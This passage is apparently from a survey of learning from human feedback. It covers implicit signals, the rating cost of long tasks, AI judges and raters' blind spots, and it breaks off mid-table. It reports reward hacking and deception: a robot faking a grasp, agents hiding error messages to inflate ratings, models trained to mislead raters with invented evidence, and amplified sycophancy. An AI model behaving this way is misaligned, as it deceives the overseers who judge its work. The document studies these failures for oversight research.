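Praise caused a different problem. In one of the two collections of conversations that Liu and colleagues studied, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users trying to get a model to break its rules, who praised it when it did. An algorithm that reinforced every praised answer would also reinforce the rule-breaking ones.

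Liu and colleagues then tested whether users' reactions could improve small language models. They trained some directly on positive and negative labels with KTO. Others learned from new answers written by a stronger model, which in one version could see the user's complaint. These are the scores for one model, Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations from a collection called WildChat:

| Training | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Longer, harder questions (WildBench) |
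|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Positive and negative labels only | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The complaints helped most on short questions and lowered scores on harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions were already clear and detailed, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may have followed them less closely. Labels alone made almost no difference on short questions and also lowered scores on the harder ones. Designers can use follow-up messages to see where an assistant disappoints people, but the evidence that models learn well from them is still weak.

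Edits are more specific, because they show which words the user changed. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gao and colleagues on learning people's preferences from their edits to a model's text. But someone may edit a good draft because they have changed their mind or are writing for a different reader.

Abandonment is an even vaguer signal, because people also stop using a tool when they finish a project or change teams. In Nam and colleagues' data, developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

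Simple measures of a conversation can be just as weak. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) found that users rated a health coach slightly higher when it responded faster (a correlation of −0.18 between rating and response time) and when its messages were longer (0.07). Training the coach on message length instead of ratings would mostly teach it to write more.

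*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) reports that small changes to an app's interface can noticeably change how much implicit feedback people give and what kind. If a new layout makes the "try again" button easier to find, more people may press it even though the answers are as good as before. The guidelines recommend combining several signals, since it is hard to tell what a person meant from any one of them.

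### The cost in privacy

Even a thumbs-up can reduce a user's privacy. *Who's in Charge?* notes that Anthropic keeps rated Claude conversations for longer than ordinary ones. But the user at least decides when to give a rating, whereas a system that relies on implicit signals has to record people continuously, including when they are talking to someone else or reacting to bad news.

Follow-up messages can contain code, health details or family matters. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on such conversations could leak private information, and ask others to use their method only for research. The design guidelines advise against basing recommendations on implicit feedback about private or sensitive topics. Coroiu and colleagues point out that systems that monitor workers in European factories must also comply with data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

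Telling people how their reactions will be used may also change those reactions. Cui and colleagues told participants that they were recording their reactions for research but, to keep the expressions natural, did not explain how they would use them. The participants had consented to the study and were debriefed afterwards. A company selling a home robot would have to explain the camera's purpose from the start, and owners who know that a frown will train the robot may begin to frown on purpose, which would make their expressions a form of explicit rating.

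## Why long tasks need more ratings than people can give

Even an owner who always rates a home robot honestly may not have time to give enough ratings, because one rating of a long run contains very little information about any single choice the robot made.

### One score for a thousand choices

Suppose a run consists of T independent choices, each worth 1 point if correct and 0 if not. An untrained agent gets each one correct half the time. A rater watches the whole run and reports the exact total. To find out whether left is the correct turn at one fork, the agent can compare the average total of the runs in which it turned left there with the average of those in which it turned right.

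If left is right, the two averages should differ by 1 point, but the other T − 1 choices also affect the totals. A choice that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 has a variance of 1/4, so the others contribute (T − 1)/4. With n rated runs, half in each group, the variance of the difference between the averages is

(T − 1)/4 × (2/n + 2/n) = (T − 1)/n

The standard error is the square root of this. For a difference of 1 point to equal two standard errors, 1 = 2√((T − 1)/n), which gives

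n = 4(T − 1)

| Choices per run | Rated runs needed | Viewing time at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 6 hours |
| 100 | 396 | 66 hours |
| 1,000 | 3,996 | 666 hours |

The last row amounts to nearly 17 working weeks. The same runs can test all 1,000 choices at once, but the agent would still pick the wrong option for about 23 of them, because an estimate falls two standard errors too low about 2.3% of the time.

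Comparing averages treats the other choices as noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) instead estimates all the step rewards together by finding the values that best fit the totals. With exact totals, about 1,001 suitable runs would be enough in this example, but they would still take 167 hours.

Real raters don't report exact totals. If their scores are typically off by σ points, the number of runs rises to 4(T − 1) + 16σ². An error of 20 points on a 1,000-point scale would raise it to 10,396. If the rater only says whether a run was better or worse than usual, the agent needs about 2π(T − 1) runs, or 6,277.

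Real systems can need fewer ratings mainly because their choices are not all separate. A walking robot repeats similar steps, so a reward model can apply what it learns from one step to many others. This let Christiano and colleagues train agents with a few thousand comparisons or fewer. A long task with many different kinds of decision has less of this repetition.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a more general result. If the recorded runs cover the situations and actions that a better policy would use, learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the length of the run. The theorem rules out exponential growth in the data needed, but learning from totals could still require 1,000 times as much data for runs of 1,000 steps. The result is therefore much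 more useful when a program can score millions of runs than when a person has to rate them.

### Rating every step

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes outcome supervision, where the learner sees every step but gets a label only for the result, from process supervision, where each step has its own label. A third option is to label every k steps.

In the example, rating each step separately removes the noise from the other choices. One run with 1,000 correct ratings would settle every choice and take 83 minutes at five seconds per rating. If the rater instead gave one score for every ten choices, the agent would need 36 runs, or six hours of viewing and 3,600 scores.

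Step labels have also worked better than outcome labels in practice. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step labels were better at picking the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem, at every amount of training data tested. A larger reward model supplied the step labels, so the comparison did not measure how well people would label the same steps.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for step labels that grows as T/ln T when a single faulty step is hidden in a chain of T steps. Step labels then require about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. The theorem of Jia and colleagues allows a gap of that size.

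All of this requires that the rater can judge a step when it happens. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, argue that for self-driving cars and robots it is easier to call a whole run good or bad than to give a reward at each step. *PBSD* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that search and use tools, where an action's relevance often becomes clear only in hindsight.

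A software agent might read an old configuration file at step 40 that turns out to explain a crash at step 600. A rater who scores step 40 immediately will probably mark it down, because reading the file looks like wasted time. If the rater waits instead, they have to watch the whole run and then work out which steps contributed to the outcome, which is the credit assignment problem that step ratings were supposed to solve.

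### What the agent never tries

A rater can only score what the agent does. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the rater can tell only whether the agent succeeded. An agent that chooses at random will succeed on average once in 1,048,576 runs. If each run lasts ten minutes, that is about 20 years of continuous viewing, and nearly every rating will be "bad".

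Positive ratings for partial progress can help, as they did when people trained agents to drive in the game Enduro, but only if the agent makes some progress and the rater recognises it.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows the limit in a simplified model of language model training. Training raises the probability of rewarded responses, so a correct solution that starts at zero probability stays there. Real language models give most responses at least a tiny probability, so the practical limit is usually how many attempts the designer can run. A demonstration or advice can introduce an action that the agent would take too long to find, but a rating alone cannot.

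### Limited attention

The arithmetic so far assumes that the rater notices everything. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyses what happens when people comparing two items miss some of the differences. In Xing's model, the probability of choosing the first item is

P = σ(η + βΔ)

Δ is how much better the first item is, as judged by someone who has considered everything relevant. β is the amount of attention, η is any tendency to favour one item regardless of quality, and σ converts the result to a probability.

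With η at 0, a rater who gives full attention (β = 1) to two items that differ by 0.2 has a 55% chance of choosing the better one. A rater who gives a tenth of that attention (β = 0.1) to items that differ by 2 has the same chance. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A reward model trained on the choices alone treats both differences as small, and more choices of the same kind won't help distinguish them.

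When a rater's attention (β) is low, the information in each label is roughly proportional to the square of that attention. Under Xing's bound, identifying the better of two items that differ by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 4 labels at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1. If a rater spreads a fixed amount of attention evenly over a run, a run ten times longer could therefore need about a hundred times as many labels for each step.

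This part of the analysis applies to any yes-or-no label with the same formula, including good-or-bad ratings. For these ratings, Δ is how far the behaviour is above or below the rater's standard for "good", and η is the rater's leniency. Someone who says "good" unless they notice a problem has a high η and a low β. Their ratings may look very consistent while containing almost no information. Xing doesn't prove the same result for scales with many classes.

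Other results apply only to comparisons. If attention varies between pairs, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle. Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on the website Chatbot Arena. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from combining votes by many people on many kinds of question rather than from limited attention.

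Response times could help separate cases where two options are nearly equal from cases where the difference is hidden. Xing also analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was nearer a target angle. Their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally near the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Nobody has shown that response times help in this way for ratings of long runs.

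### Making each rating go further

One way to handle the shortage of ratings is to let the agent practise in simulation and have people rate only some of its runs. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button over about 3,000 runs of 300 steps each. People scored whole runs from 0 to 10, and a reward model trained on about 300 scores was enough for the arm to perform well.

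Simulation made the other runs easy and safe, but it didn't make each score more informative. The task was also a favourable case because it was short and repetitive. A policy that works in simulation may still fail on a real robot.

The system also chose which runs to show people. It predicted the return of each new run, grouped runs with similar predictions and picked one from near the centre of each group, so raters saw a range of good and bad runs instead of many similar ones. The researchers did not test this choice separately. There is better evidence for choosing questions carefully in the diabetes simulation by Erskine and colleagues, where votes on uncertain actions helped more than votes on random ones. However, choosing better questions doesn't help raters notice what is hidden in them.

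Ratings can also be more useful when an environment reward exists. Tetris agents trained on ratings learned quickly but played far worse than the best programs. Environment reward defines the goal exactly, but agents learn from it slowly. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to combine the two in Mountain Car. They combined each of two models of human ratings, one typical and one the best of 19, with a Sarsa agent that learned from environment reward.

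The most successful method left the agent's learning rule alone and changed only how it chose actions. It picked the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + w × Ĥ(s, a)

where Q is the agent's own estimate of the action value and Ĥ is the predicted human rating. The weight w shrank by 2% after each attempt, so about 13% of it remained after 100 attempts. The ratings guided the agent early on, when Q was poor, and then gave way to its own experience.

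With both rating models, this method earned more reward over 500 attempts than Sarsa alone or the ratings alone. Most of the successful combinations also ended up better than Sarsa did after 1,000 attempts, so the ratings improved the agent's final performance as well as its learning speed. Methods that changed the agent's model at the start generally did badly, and giving the agent the predicted rating as an extra input made it worse than Sarsa alone. The results come from one small task and depended on the agent's initial estimates. Knox and Stone expected ratings to help most when the agent must explore for a long time before any reward arrives, can get stuck on a mediocre solution, or receives a noisy reward.

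*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used a related approach for Atari games. People marked actions and game situations in recordings as good or bad, and several neural networks learned to predict these labels. The system added a bonus to the game's own reward only when the networks largely agreed, which limited the harm from guesses about unfamiliar situations. The agent scored 21.4% more than a human expert in Bowling and about the same as one in Skiing.

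### Programs and AI models as judges

A program can sometimes check an outcome without a person, for example by comparing a final answer with a reference or running code against a set of tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this method and reports that most open reasoning models now rely on it.

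The checks cost little to run, but they make mistakes. Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for example by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Code tests more often err by accepting wrong solutions, because they don't cover every case. AI judges also tend to accept wrong answers.

Random errors mainly slow learning. In Rad and colleagues' model, the speed of learning increases with 1 − f − m, where f is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and m is the share of correct ones that it rejects. When this value is zero, the agent learns nothing, and when it is negative, the agent learns the wrong behaviour. One study that Gupta and Joshi review reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and the trained model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. Errors that an agent can learn to trigger are far more harmful,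 even when they are rare at first.

Many tasks are hard to check with a program. A computer-use agent operates ordinary desktop software by clicking and typing, and that software rarely reports whether the agent has done what the user wanted. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) therefore used an AI model to judge whether the task was complete. The model received the user's instruction and the final screenshot, but not the agent's earlier actions or reasoning.

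### Correcting an AI judge's errors

Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 60 tasks per application for 42 applications on each of macOS, Windows and Linux, or 7,560 tasks in all. They used two-thirds for training and kept the rest as calibration tasks to measure the judge's errors. They compared the judge's answers on these with labels of whether the agent had really succeeded, and estimated f and m separately for each operating system.

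The correction follows from what the judge says on average. Let s be 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let r be the judge's answer, also 1 or 0. After a failure, r averages f. After a success, it averages 1 − m. Both cases fit the formula

average of r = f + (1 − m − f)s

Solving for s gives the corrected reward:

(r − f)/(1 − m − f)

If f is 0.1 and m is 0.3, an answer of "complete" becomes a reward of 1.5 and "not complete" becomes about −0.17. The average reward is then 1 for a successful run (0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17) and 0 for a failed run (0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17). The correction is unbiased as long as the error rates are right and 1 − m − f is above zero.

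The researchers trained agents with raw and corrected rewards and tested them on three established sets of tasks:

| Success rate | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw reward | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected reward | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw reward | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
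| Separate agents, corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Training on an AI judge's answers helped in every case, without anyone rating the training runs. Separate agents trained with corrected rewards scored an average of 12.6 percentage points higher than the starting agent, and 5.1 points higher than separate agents trained with raw rewards.

Why the correction helped is much less clear. It subtracts one constant and divides by another, which doesn't change which policy earns the most when runs have a fixed length. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes make no difference to this type of training in expectation, though they can affect its stability. If bias in the raw rewards were the main problem, the correction should help the single agent most, because its three systems have different error rates. But it added only 1.4 to 2.0 points there, while separate agents gained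 up to 8.5. The larger rewards may have suited the training settings better, or chance may have played a part, since the table gives only one result for each setup.

The formula is more clearly useful for measuring success rates. If the same judge passes 40% of runs, the true success rate is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.6, or 50%.

Error rates can also change as the agent improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker without reference answers wrongly accepted 32% of incorrect answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one. If an agent improved that much during training, an error rate measured at the start would be far too low by the end.

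The correction also adds no information about individual steps, because the agent still gets one yes-or-no answer per run. With 1,000 choices and the error rates above, the earlier arithmetic gives about 17,000 runs instead of 6,277. An AI judge makes it practical to collect that many verdicts, but the agent still has to carry out the runs.

### How agents learn in 2026, and what people still label

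Language model agents that carry out long tasks typically learn from a reward for the final outcome, according to *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on such agents and found that this single reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have responded mainly by generating step-by-step signals automatically. Companies may train their agents differently from how published research describes.

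*AdaStep* compares what happened after different actions in similar situations, and gives more weight to comparisons where the action, rather than later events, explains most of the difference in results. *AttnSR* (2026) divides the final reward among steps according to how strongly the model's attention links them. The paper treats these links as a rough guide to relevance, not as proof that a step caused the result.

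Assigning credit to individual actions seems to help more as tasks get longer. In *How Much, Then Where* (2026), agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation. Compared with spreading credit evenly, assigning it to individual actions raised the success rate by 0.4 percentage points in runs of up to five actions and by 5.6 points in runs of more than 20. These figures come from training each method only once.

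People still have to decide what counts as success, write the reference answers and tests, and label enough runs to measure the judge's errors. The number of labels needed depends on the precision required, not on the length of the runs. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of failures, 900 labelled failures are enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point. Labelling them takes five hours if a person can check each final result in 20 seconds. It takes longer if the person has to open files or retrace the agent's steps, and someone has to repeat the check as the agent changes.

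## When the rater cannot tell good work from bad

A person can check an agent's final result in 20 seconds only if the result shows whether the agent succeeded. If it doesn't, even a careful rater can be consistently wrong. Averaging more ratings reduces random error, but it will not correct this kind of error because other raters in the same position would make the same mistake.

Raters can fail to tell good work from bad because they see too little of it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

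Other raters can see all of the work but lack the skill to judge it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed short programs containing deliberately inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They still missed many bugs that AI models caught, partly because they did not know the software libraries involved.

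A skilled rater may also run out of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to choose between two answers about a passage that would take roughly 15 minutes to read. Even before the model received the training described below, they chose wrongly more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

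### How hiding an error can earn a better rating

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when an agent learns from a rater with a partial view. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, instead of the full run s. The rater considers every run that could have produced the log, gives each a probability B(s | o), and judges the log by its expected return:

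G_obs = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

G(s) is the true return of run s, and G_obs(s) is the return the rater expects given the log of that run. The rater compares logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using G_obs. A system that assumes the rater saw everything will learn G_obs and train the agent to maximise it.

In one example, an agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver. It can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5 because the user dislikes hidden errors.

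If the log shows only the driver, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. The true returns in these two cases are 1 and −5, respectively. If the rater thinks the cases are equally likely, they value the log at the average, −2.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return expected by the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
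| CUDA failed, error reported | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | Both installed | 11 | 11 |

The rater prefers the hidden failure to the reported one, although the hidden failure is worse. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that reports errors averages 3.5, both in fact and as the rater sees it. An agent that hides errors averages 3 but appears to the rater to average 4.5, so training favours hiding errors.

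The rater in this example is already quite suspicious. A rater who gives a hidden failure probability p values the driver-only log at 1 − 6p. This is higher than −4 whenever p is below 5/6, so the rater will prefer a log that reports errors only if they are more than 83% sure of a hidden failure.

A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Trying to install it gives an average reward of −2.5, so the agent should stop after the driver, for a reward of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that a driver-only log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. Training then favours an agent that tries to install CUDA and reports the likely failure, because the rater scores this higher than stopping.

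### The two failures and the theorem

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and define both using the rater's errors. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each error is 0 if there is no excess.

- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error than a reference policy and also looks better to the rater.
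- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return.

In the examples, the reference is the policy with the highest true return. Hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. In the second case, trying to install CUDA lowers the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but also lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive.

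Suppose one policy looks best to the rater but is not truly best, while another is truly best but does not look best. Lang and colleagues proved that the first must show at least one of these failures relative to the second. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons from a rater who follows the formula above. It also assumes that a given run always produces the same observation and that the rater's beliefs do not change with the agent's policy. If the rater knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, the average return they expected would equal the true one.

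The theorem does not show how often these failures occur or how serious they are. It covers comparisons, but separate ratings would have the same problem if the rater scored each log by its expected return.

### When modelling the rater's view helps

A designer who knows what the rater sees and believes can try to infer the true returns from the ratings. Lang and colleagues proved that the comparisons determine these returns, up to an added constant, provided that any change to the step rewards that alters the return of some run also alters at least one of the rater's expected returns.

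The CUDA example does not meet this condition, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely, their answers show only that the two returns average 11. Both true returns are 11, but returns of 21 for suppressing errors and 1 for showing them would fit the rater's answers equally well. A system that learned these incorrect returns would train the agent to suppress errors.

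In another example, the agent installs a package that by default prints nothing when it succeeds. The condition holds in this case, so the comparisons contain enough information to recover the true returns.

The researchers tested both examples with simulated raters, using two settings for each. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that modelled the rater's view found it in three of the four cases. In one of those three, the comparisons were not enough to identify the best policy, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

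If the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. But real raters have different beliefs, and nobody could list every run a person might imagine in a complex task. Showing the rater more is often simpler. In the CUDA example, a log that included the agent's commands would reveal the suppressed errors.

### When training made wrong answers more convincing

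Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback could make real people worse at spotting errors. They used seven-billion-parameter language models, which are small and old by today's standards. For questions about long passages, they trained one model with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

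Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Measure | Reading, reward model for this task | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
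| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after the models were trained, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first setup, the raters would have judged more accurately by guessing. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the raters wrote.

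Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute whether this training was realistic. They found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

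Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the language model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

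They did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' models still stands. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training has an effect this large. A reward model that is not given the passage has the same problem as Lang and colleagues' rater, since it can reward an argument for sounding right but cannot check whether it is right. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

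*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate experiment. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating. In a test called Marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more of the three other kinds of misleading language the study measured. Ratings and misleading language can therefore rise together, but these results don't show whether raters became worse at detecting errors.

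### More skill, more time and smaller pieces

Practice can make raters more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were 75.1% accurate in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when people from the same pool had more experience. Some of the improvement might have come from weaker raters dropping out. The answers used to score the ratings came from human experts, so any mistake the experts shared with the raters would have counted as correct.

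General experience is not always enough, as the Python reviewers' gaps in library knowledge showed.

Raters can also miss flaws when they have unlimited time. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave people as long as they wanted to find flaws in summaries. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Working alone, people found these flaws only 27% of the time. They would probably have found fewer in three minutes, but the study did not compare time limits.

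Rating intermediate steps can reveal errors that the final result hides. A rater who sees the command that suppresses errors can give it a low rating before the agent produces a clean log. But the rater has to understand what the command does. The mathematics experiments described earlier did not measure how well people judge steps.

Splitting a task into parts helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. For example, checking one sentence is usually easier than checking a whole answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some parts of a research task will still require difficult judgements. To decide whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals, someone may have to judge how relevant an experiment is, and experts may disagree. The paper leaves open how much splitting makes such research easier to judge.

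### AI critics as assistants

An AI critic reads a piece of work and points out possible flaws. The person still gives the rating but can check these criticisms instead of searching for every flaw alone. Saunders and colleagues gave people up to eight criticisms for each summary.

| Result for deliberately flawed summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
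| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With help, people made more criticisms, but the share that were valid barely changed. The figures imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Help also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. It caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also flagged more trivial problems and more bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with CriticGPT wrote much more complete reviews than reviewers working alone, and they flagged fewer trivial or nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

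CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no criticism gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this gap may have arisen because CriticGPT selected which answers people reviewed, and some people may have accepted false criticisms.

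Neither study tested whether agents trained on the assisted ratings behaved better. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own, which could make the training worse.

### When the help misleads the rater

Jain and colleagues varied what an AI fact-checker showed to raters. They focused on 280 sentences where it was unsure of its own verdict.

| Help shown to the rater | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
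|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a significant change |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning helped most when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. Quotations from sources gave people something to check without telling them what to conclude. The best system used the AI's rating when the AI was confident, and otherwise a majority vote of people who saw quotations. It was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

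In the later round, when raters had more practice, the quotations no longer produced a significant improvement. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help. Designers therefore need to keep testing an assistant as its users improve. One way is to plant errors in its advice, as *EduPanel* (2026) did with 12 experts who rated teaching videos.

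*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people judging AI answers that were correct half the time. Explanations led people to accept more answers. When the explanations argued only for the answer, a very high share of the answers people accepted were wrong. That share was lowest when people saw points both for and against the answer.

Debate takes this idea further by having two AI models argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The evidence for it is mixed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that early tests on reading comprehension often failed to improve judges' accuracy. The opposing arguments in Jain and colleagues' study did not help either.

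*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what people believed before a debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. On related topics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate with one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with a debate between two opponents. With human advisers, judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

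Assistants that help raters may not improve fast enough to keep up with the agents being rated. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games, in which debate worked best but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more useful criticisms, but their own answers were harder to criticise. The models could also recognise some poor answers without being able to point out the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A critic's failure to report flaws is therefore not good evidence that an answer has none.

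### What is still easy to judge

Some tasks are much easier to judge than to do. OpenAI's simulated robot learned to do a backflip from feedback that took a person less than an hour to give. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

Saunders and colleagues used logic puzzles in which the solver assigns true or false to each of several letters so that every rule in a list holds. Nine letters have 512 possible combinations, but checking an answer takes only one pass through the rules.

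Other tasks have no check that is both short and complete:

| Task | What a rater needs to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | Watch the robot | None, if the view is clear |
| Logic puzzle | Check each rule once | None, for a short list |
| Program | Understand the code or test every kind of input | A few simple tests can miss errors |
| Summary of a long text | Compare it with the text | Reading takes time |
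| Factual claim | Find and assess reliable sources | Sources may be missing or misleading |
| Relevance of an experiment | Weigh it against other evidence | Experts may disagree |

A critic can make some of these tasks easier to judge by pointing to a specific line of code or a missing fact, because checking a flaw is easier than finding it. Training can also make an easy task harder to judge. Raters could easily recognise a successful grasp until the robot learned to put its gripper in front of the camera, where it could appear to hold an object it hadn't grasped.

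## When training exploits the rater's approval

When people train an agent on their ratings, it learns to repeat tricks that fool them, such as the robot's fake grasp. If they used the ratings only to measure performance, such a trick would just give them one wrong score. Training makes highly rated behaviour more likely, even when the rater has overrated it. Positive reward cycles arise this way, and so can answers with errors hidden from the rater. A mistake that affects only a few ratings can therefore shape much of what an agent does.

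### How a small bias grows

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a language model can either agree with it or correct it. Before training, the model agrees 10% of the time. When raters compare the two answers, they choose the one that agrees 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement has a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Language model training usually balances predicted reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the policy that strikes this balance best:

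new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(t × reward)

The number t is the optimisation pressure, and a higher t means a weaker penalty. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections have another, each unit increase in t multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22.

| Pressure t | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
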